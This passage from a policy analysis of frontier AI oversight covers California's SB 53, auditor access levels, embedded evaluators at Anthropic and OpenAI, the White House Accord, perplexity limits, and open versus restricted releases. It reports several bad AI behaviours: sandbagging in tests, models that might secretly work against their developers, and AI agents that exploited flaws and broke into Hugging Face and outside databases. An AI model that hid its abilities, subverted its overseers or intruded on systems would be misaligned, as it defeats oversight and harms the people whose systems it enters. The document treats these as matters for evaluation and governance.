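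In the example above, the question about differences in ability would have revealed the hacking skill whether or not the company considered it a catastrophic risk, so it is a better question than the one California asks now. It still depends on an honest answer, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to check one. They think companies have little reason to mislead, because a written record could later prove them wrong. This argument is convincing for a model that the public will eventually use. If a model never leaves the company and harms nobody outside it, the company's own staff are the people most likely to catch a false report.

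### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars companies from punishing covered employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Nobody else has a private right to sue under the act.

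The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is its narrow definition of a "covered" employee. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), protected employees in general. The final law protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who works on training might be the first to notice a dangerous ability, but may fall outside the definition. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

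New York's law has no equivalent protection, so a New York employee who knows that a quarterly summary is false has less reason to feel safe reporting it. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

Even good whistleblower protection works only if an employee understands that something is wrong and accepts the risk to their career. But it is one of the few checks that can expose a false report about a model nobody outside the company has seen, and it places little burden on a careful company.

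### The first year of SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November. The study finds that several risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now well documented, because models have since exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. It calls the law a critical first step, valuable mainly because it produces evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims.

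The study recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. These are basic questions, which suggests that the "trust but verify" approach relies far more on trust than on verification.

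The study's writers know the law unusually well, but they aren't detached from it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the state report that shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The study discloses both moves.

Outsiders can't yet check its judgement against official figures. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the office's first report on incidents. The incident data will be anonymised and combined, so readers may learn roughly how many incidents companies reported but not which company had them.

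### Boilerplate, secrets and unread reports

A company can satisfy a disclosure law with pages of careful wording that tell readers nothing. SB 53 gives companies a reason to do this, because they write their own frameworks and the state can fine them for breaking those frameworks, and vague promises are harder to break. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. SB 53 required it, at most, to publish the change and a reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law falls far short of what the public needs.

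It would help to require companies to answer fixed questions with numbers, such as what share of training changes a human reviewed. Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. That ban is much easier to enforce against a false number than against a general assurance such as "We maintain appropriate human oversight," which any company could give.

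Companies also fear that reports will give away secrets to rivals or attackers. The laws let them redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one. California's officials must also "strongly consider" such risks before passing incident reports to other parts of government, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

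These protections address most of the worry about rivals, but they also limit outside scrutiny. The case for disclosure was that many outsiders could judge the risk, and for internal models only a few officials in each state can now do so. Publishing a short list of abilities, without methods, would restore some of that scrutiny, though even a bare list might help some attackers.

The officials who do receive the reports may lack the expertise to judge them. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's new office belongs to a financial regulator. New York at least has a way to pay specialists, because large developers must cover the office's costs. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines have built the necessary expertise and secure systems. But they would also send regulators the underlying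 test data, which experts would need because they can do little with a summary.

A report can be useful later even if nobody understands it when it arrives. It shows that the company knew about an ability by a certain date, which outsiders could not establish for most of the 2026 incidents. If the model then causes harm, prosecutors and legislators can see what the company knew and what it told the state. That gives the company a reason to take the report seriously, but it does not help the people harmed in the meantime. To catch a problem earlier, someone competent has to read the reports and test their claims. In September 2026 California passed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

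## Independent auditors and common standards

Auditors who work for neither the companies nor the government could test the companies' claims. Supporters of private auditing see weaknesses in both company and government testing. A developer earns money from a release, so it has a reason to test its own model leniently. Government testers are short of staff, and the officials above them can restrict a model without publishing a reason, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. A qualified auditor with no stake in the release could check several companies against one standard, and readers could compare the results.

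Ball argued for private verification in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He opposed a government takeover of the frontier companies, partly because foreign nationals make up as much as half of their research staff and a government project might not be able to employ them. He also opposed licensing, because he thought that the risks of a general-purpose technology were too varied for one agency to handle and that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency. But he thought Mythos had shown that leaving the companies alone was unlikely to work either.

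His alternative combined a national transparency law and specialised government testing with a network of private organisations that would inspect the largest developers. The inspectors would check whether the developers' safeguards and security matched their claims, and could answer questions from federal officials. He named METR, Apollo Research, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples. He left open who would pay the inspectors and what would happen after a bad inspection.

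### What it takes to check a claim

A company might overstate a model's dangerous ability for publicity or understate it to avoid restrictions. Even honest staff might fail to draw it out in testing.

An evaluator can confirm that a model has an ability by getting the model to demonstrate it. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because a failure may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong prompts or made too few attempts. If a model completes an attack only about once in 87 attempts, as in the earlier 20-step example, an evaluator needs about 260 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

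The evaluator needs time and computing power. The company has to supply the version of the model that its claim is about, with the safeguards switched off, because otherwise a refusal could look like an inability. To be testable, the claim must state the task, the success rate and the amount of human help. The evaluator also needs to know how the company ran its own tests, including the scaffold it used, which is the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work through many steps. A different scaffold can change the same model's score a lot.

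In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations are less accurate for several AI agents working together than for a single model. An auditor who had tested one OpenAI agent alone might have learned little about what a group of them would do to Hugging Face.

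### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) describes three levels of access that a company could give an outside evaluator. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access, meaning they can send the model prompts and read its answers. They can also read the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters that check prompts and answers, and use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The company tells them in general terms what its own tests found. The evaluators have at least 20 business days, the period that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

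AL2 lets evaluators train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. They can also see the probability the model assigns to each token it produces, so they can estimate its performance more accurately from fewer attempts. The company describes its own test methods in detail.

At AL3, evaluators can examine and alter the calculations inside the model. The company gives the evaluators its full internal test reports, the transcripts and the design of its scaffold, and allows more than 20 business days for the evaluation.

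Each level leaves some room for error:

| Level | The company overstates an ability | The company understates it | Testing misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Possible, because the company can blame a failure to reproduce its result on the evaluator's prompts | Possible, unless ordinary prompting brings the ability out | Likely for rare or hidden abilities |
| AL2 | Difficult, because the evaluator can repeat much of the company's method | Harder, though the company still chooses which results to describe | Less likely, because of further training and more precise estimates |
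| AL3 | The company would have to falsify its records | The company would have to falsify or hide its records | Still possible if nobody thinks to look for the ability |

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Ball replied that Project Glasswing's partners took the danger seriously, and that the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had called an urgent meeting with bank leaders about it. These reactions are indirect evidence, and the AI Security Institute's tests were much better evidence. With AL2 access, an evaluator could also have repeated Anthropic's own tests on Mythos Preview and an older model to check how much more capable the newer model was.

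AL3 also helps detect sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly in tests. Researchers have detected it most successfully when they could look inside the model. But they did that work on open models, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed one.

Companies have often provided less access than AL1. For example, outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic models from 2025. Companies have reasons for caution, since an evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, or plan a real attack with a version that never refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own computers and limiting what each evaluator can see. They consider AL2 clearly feasible and suggest AL3 for large jumps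 in ability when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

### State audit laws

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to the kind of safety-framework law that California and New York have. California's two auditing laws regulate the auditors themselves. SB 813 covers standards, and AB 1405 covers a state register of auditors. Without rules of this kind, a company could hire a consultant who favors it and call the result an audit.

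Registering auditors or requiring companies to undergo audits does not let an auditor stop a release or publish findings against a company's wishes, unless the law also grants those powers. State audits are therefore most useful when the findings go to someone who can act on them, such as an official who can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework.

### Evaluators inside the companies

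On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators can watch a model's training and ask staff about their decisions, which an outsider who receives a finished model cannot do.

The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

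Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publish its analysis of the company's risks, incidents and practices without giving Anthropic a veto. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. Anthropic had broader powers to redact METR's November report on the pace of its research.

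Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Six people probably can't do a complete audit, but a small team can check a particular claim, as METR did when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

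OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire will study the insides of OpenAI's models, which may bring its access close to AL3. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check whether the company's models could secretly work against it. They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
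- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot make redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

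In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The arrangement also has a narrower purpose than checking a company's claims about dangerous capabilities, since OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. A model could pass all four of Apollo's checks and still be able to help a customer break into a power company.

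### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extended the idea of outside auditing to the rest of the large American developers.

Some reports refer to the White House Accord by another name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives this as the title of the text that Trump posted online as the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses the same title for the same four-point plan with the same signatories.

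Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company promised four layers of control. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an external auditor will check it independently, and a board committee will receive reports from all of them.

The accord gives the auditor the narrow task of assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works without knowing whether the company has described its model's hacking ability correctly. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing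 method.

On 3 December, the White House and the companies set dates for these measures (CNA, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor and form its internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date.

Neither the Accord nor the announced terms for embedded evaluators let an auditor stop a release. They differ more on what the auditor can examine and publish:

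| Auditor | What it examines | Can it publish its findings? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Almost everything Anthropic's own risk staff can see, except for a few categories such as customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Yes, after redactions in agreed categories |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Details still unsettled in October | Anthropic reserves the right to approve their reports at first |
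| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | Yes, after redactions of confidential information |
| External auditor under the Accord | Whether a company's controls and monitoring work | The Accord leaves this open |

The administration also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to carry out the Accord. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

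### Perplexity as a shared threshold

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one such standard in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on limits to their models' capabilities and not cross them until they could understand and monitor the models better. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

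As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text has N tokens and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came in position i. Its log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws, so developers can often forecast it before they train a model.

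OpenAI measures its models' prediction error on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct token has risen from 37% to more than 45%. OpenAI says transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics emerged once scores fell below 0.8, though the improvement in scores looks modest.

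Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the scores. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

A perplexity limit could therefore work as a general alarm. Unlike a hacking or biology threshold, it doesn't require developers to name a danger first, so it might prompt them to look for abilities nobody had thought of. But the score doesn't show whether a model has become better at hacking, at designing viruses or at something harmless.

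A model can also become more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they are almost three years apart. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In those years, OpenAI improved its models mostly through later training and better reasoning. Within a few months of that period, its models' scores on hacking puzzles nearly tripled. A limit based on perplexity alone would probably have given no warning of that increase.

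Pachocki admits this weakness and several others, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, an objection that Microsoft's AI chief also raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so equally spaced limits would become too loose.

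In a separate statement, OpenAI said it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Before passing the first threshold, a company would have to show that people can still monitor its models adequately. But Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't name anyone to verify the results. An auditor could verify them, but would need the token probabilities that come with AL2 and the private code OpenAI uses for the measurement.

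### Who pays and who writes the rules

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

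Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without its Anthropic contract, but it could still lose a valuable partner if it issued a damaging report. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Anthropic would not pay these evaluators, but it would still decide which ones get access.

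Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. New York already charges large developers for the costs of its new AI office, and a similar charge could pay for auditors whom an independent body assigns. If officials assigned the auditors, however, they would face the same political pressure that Ball worried about with licensing.

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them say they believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make an evaluator's job harder whatever the reason for the dismissals.

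Under the Accord, the signatories meet regularly to write safety standards. They employ many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, so leaving them out would probably produce worse standards. But they could write rules that suit their own methods or that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were already unhappy in August, when the White House met the largest companies about rules it had not published.

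FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, offers a precedent for one in AI. It can fine and expel its members, but it answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI organisation that could not punish its members and had no public supervisor would be little more than a trade association.

### Promises without penalties

The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February and faced no penalty, which supports his doubts about promises.

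*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against companies that break their public promises. Enforcement would be easiest when the promise is a plain factual claim, such as having hired an independent auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the Accord uses.

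Voluntary schemes can be set up faster than laws. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's pledge, while Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December. According to the Accord, its four steps may later become law.

A law could give auditors a right to publish their findings and protect them from losing work over an unfavourable report. It could also let them block a release, but a private organisation would then hold the licensing power that Ball considered too concentrated even for a government agency. The more modest option is to require auditors to report directly to a court or regulator, which would keep the power to block a model.

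## Wide access with brief restriction

Several critics of the 2026 restrictions think that keeping the best models from most people for years would itself be dangerous, but they mostly accept a short delay. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a foreign-policy think tank, grants that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The Economist's editorial in Mint describes an evaluation period followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions as a good start. Neither gives a number of weeks.

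### Three kinds of access

People who call for wide access may want different things. A company can sell access to a model that runs on its own computers, with safeguards. It can give vetted researchers a version with fewer safeguards. Or it can publish the model's weights (its parameters) so that anyone can download them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that users can adapt a model released this way and run it without sending their data to anyone, and that the developer can't see what they do with it.

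| Kind of access | Who can use the model | Who controls the safeguards | Can the developer withdraw it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Almost any customer | The developer | Yes | Fable 5 |
| Vetted access | Approved people and organisations | The developer, who may switch some off | Yes | Mythos 5 |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Each user | No | DeepSeek V3.2 |

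The public debate is mostly about whether to restrict open-weight models. According to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter on 24 July urging Washington not to. Four days later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which keeps its frontier models closed, also opposed a blanket ban. Offering a model as a public service, without releasing its weights, would answer much of the case against long restriction.

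### Power over people without access

People with a much better model than everyone else can use it to gain power over others. The Economist imagines regulators holding back several generations of advances like Mythos, and expects that the few people with access would become very powerful. A company in that position could find flaws in any rival's software, and a government could break into computers whose owners didn't know such an attack was possible.

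Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in an essay in August. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) quotes him rejecting the idea "that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". Meta has a commercial reason to say so, because it earns its money from advertising, and giving models away costs it little and hurts rivals that charge for theirs. Those rivals have the opposite interest, so looking at motives doesn't show who is right.

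Customers can use a model offered as a public service, but the company still decides what it refuses to do and whom to cut off. Only open weights take that control away from the company. Open weights also limit what a government can do, which is part of the Cato Institute's argument in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*. When the June export order shut off Fable 5, every customer lost it at once, but a model running on their own computers would have kept working.

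The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed an earlier form of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mainly meant publishing source code and research, not selling access to a finished model. He reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms, none is likely to get far ahead, and a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But developers would still have unequal amounts of computing power, which would then matter more, so openness could shift influence from a lucky research team to whoever was already rich.

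Bostrom also pointed out that a developer who can stop being open at any time hasn't made a credible promise to share. Meta is a good example, because it still decides which models to open even though Mark Zuckerberg is the best-known advocate of openness. It released Muse Spark in April as a closed model, then published the weights of a smaller one, Muse Glimmer, in August. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and its independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

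### Small steps or one large jump

The Economist also argues that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually. If officials held back several advances and then released them together, schools, employers and security teams would have to deal with them all at once. Smaller steps let people find problems while the model is still fairly weak.

This is a good argument against long delays, but companies can also help people prepare by disclosing what a model can do. Bostrom notes that this alone gives outsiders time to plan, without handing over the technical details. A bank that knows a model can break into networks like its own can start strengthening its defenses before it can use the model. It would prepare better with the model, because it could test its own systems.

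The Stimson Center worries that officials and companies will misuse the delay gained by restricting models. It wants them to repair flaws faster and to detect intruders by their unusual behaviour, since nobody can list every flaw in advance. It fears that restrictions will use up the attention and money this work needs, and notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in 2027. But the essay doesn't show that controls on models caused the proposed cut, and a government can pay for both model controls and cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give its Glasswing partners time to repair flaws.

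### Researchers and small defenders

Safeguards on AI models can leave defenders without a tool, as Hugging Face found in July. After OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse records of the attack with frontier models from commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own computers, so they did not have to send the stolen passwords and keys in the records outside the company. SC Media reports that the analysis covered more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents.

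Hugging Face's problem was the filters on models that anyone could buy, so its case is weak evidence against withholding a model. Vetted access might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had applied before the attack and received a version without the filters. But it would still have had to send its secrets to another company, and avoiding that is a real advantage of open weights.

Researchers also need access because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, some safety research requires the weights themselves, and other scientists can't repeat experiments on models that companies have retired. Bostrom thought that outsiders might help more with safety than with capability. Developers who overrate what their system can do soon see it fail, but they can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe. Vetted researchers could correct that mistake without a general release, if the company doesn't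 pick only friendly ones.

### Rules that only large companies have read

The coalition that asked the White House to publish its review framework in September had 28 members, ranging from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the members accept that officials may have good reasons to keep some parts secret. But they insist that officials publish the standards, the requirements and how the process works, partly because Congress needs to know them as it writes its own laws. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued to obtain the framework and the administration's legal basis for it.

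Small developers are at a disadvantage as long as they have to guess at the rules. Publishing the rules would fix this without lifting any restrictions.

Public rules could still favour large companies. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says many of the industry's safety worries are sincere, but he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, many of which publish their weights. A ban on publishing the weights of frontier models would protect both companies from some of those competitors, whatever its purpose.

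### How much a release adds to the danger

Attackers already have tools, so the total harm they could do with a new model is the wrong measure of what its release would cost. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring marginal risk, the additional risk compared with what people can already use. They designed their six-step test for open weights, but it also works for other kinds of release. Suppose a company finishes a model that is excellent at hacking and sells it to everyone the same day, without cyber safeguards:

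1. Identify the threat. Take a criminal gang that can use known methods of attack but has nobody who can find new flaws. An intelligence service with its own specialists would gain less from the model.
2. Ask what the gang can do already. It has free programs that search for flaws, and it has older AI models.
3. List the existing defences. Software makers pay outsiders to report flaws, and careful organisations have several layers of protection, so one flaw is rarely enough.
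4. Estimate what the model adds. In the earlier example of a task with 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raised the share of finished tasks from 12% to 36%. If the new model improves the gang's attacks by that much, the release adds 24 percentage points, because the gang already had the first 12.
5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. They can run the new model on their own software, but on the first day they have no head start. They must also fix every serious flaw, while the gang needs only a few.
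6. State the assumptions. Real steps aren't independent, and nobody knows exactly which models the gang has.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. That judgement is out of date, because no model could then do what Mythos Preview can. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools than attackers had. Selling to everyone on the first day removes that advantage, so the release in the example fails the test. The test didn't always favour openness even in 2024, when the same researchers found a considerable marginal risk from open models that make sexual images of people without their consent.

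The marginal risk of releasing the hacking model falls over time, as defenders repair flaws and competitors start offering similar models. Once the gang can get an equally good model elsewhere, holding this one back prevents very little harm. Restriction is most useful in the first weeks, as long as defenders use that time to repair flaws. A public service with good safeguards could open earlier, but open weights should come later, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights after a mistake.

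Kapoor and colleagues warn that their test doesn't account for the benefits of a release or the downsides of delaying it, and that it covers only known dangers. A model may also have abilities that nobody has noticed.

### The case for keeping frontier weights closed

Those unnoticed abilities are a strong reason to keep the best models closed for longer. A company can still release a closed model later, but it can't recall published weights when somebody discovers a new danger.

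In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain (2026) base a system of permanent access tiers on this asymmetry. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for under $200 of computing power. A developer's pre-release tests therefore reveal little about the altered copies people will use later.

Their first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models with open weights that people may use anonymously. The second is for research and development, with stricter checks on users for more capable models. The third contains models at or near the frontier. Nobody may publish their weights, and only vetted organisations may use them, with records of who does what.

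A regulator or an independent body, instead of the developer, would rate each model from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the possible consequences in its field (D), and its use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

A moderately capable model that can act unsupervised for long periods could therefore end up in the third tier. Toh and Jain set no time limit on that tier. They admit that it concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights can leak, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway.

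Their evidence supports a ban on publishing frontier weights better than it supports the rest of the third tier. Read literally, the tier would take Fable 5 away from ordinary customers, even though Anthropic can still correct or withdraw it. Safety training can be removed cheaply, which is a reason to keep the weights private, but this doesn't show that a well-guarded service is unsafe for the public to use.

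Bostrom's main worry about openness also applies most strongly to developers who share what their rivals need. If the leading developer needs another six months to make a very advanced system safe and its rivals are close behind, it may lose its lead by waiting. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the safeguards. A developer whose safety measures make its system slower is also at a disadvantage when competition is close. Bostrom thought these effects would probably increase the risk of a catastrophe for humanity, though he favoured openness about safety methods and goals. Selling access to a model helps rivals less than publishing its weights, although they can try to train their own models on its answers.

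### Weeks or years

Most restrictions on whole models in 2026 lasted weeks. The public release of Fable 5 came nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. The restrictions on the strongest hacking functions have no end date, though Anthropic has loosened its own.

The objection to secret rules applies to restrictions of any length, because a small company needs to know the rules of a 30-day review as much as those of a two-year review.

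The case for gradual adaptation counts against a restriction only if the restriction is long. Epoch AI estimated in September that scores on its capabilities index were rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, delaying a model's release by six weeks adds less than two points to the jump in publicly available capabilities when it comes out. A two-year delay adds about 28 points, more than five times the average lead that Brinton estimated for Anthropic's internal models over its public ones.

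Concentration of power also usually takes years, since a company or government needs time to turn better models into lasting control over others. But a short head start can sometimes produce a permanent advantage. For example, an intelligence agency that breaks into a foreign network during a 30-day review may still have access when the review ends.

Waiting a few weeks for a new model does little harm to a small security firm if criminals don't have it either, and academic researchers can usually wait that long. The firm is in more trouble if attackers have stolen the model or built an equally good one. Putting the model on general sale won't fully solve the firm's problem if the public version refuses the hacking work the firm needs to do.

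## How long a capability stays inside a few firms

Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals works only until they can get a similar one elsewhere. Secrecy has the same limit, because others may find what a company has hidden. Supporters of company discretion, government review, audits and wide access all need to know how long a company's head start lasts. If it lasts weeks, a 30-day review may use up most of it. If it lasts years, whoever controls the model could gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

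The lag of open-weight models matters most, because a rival company may catch up first but can still put safeguards on its own model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better.

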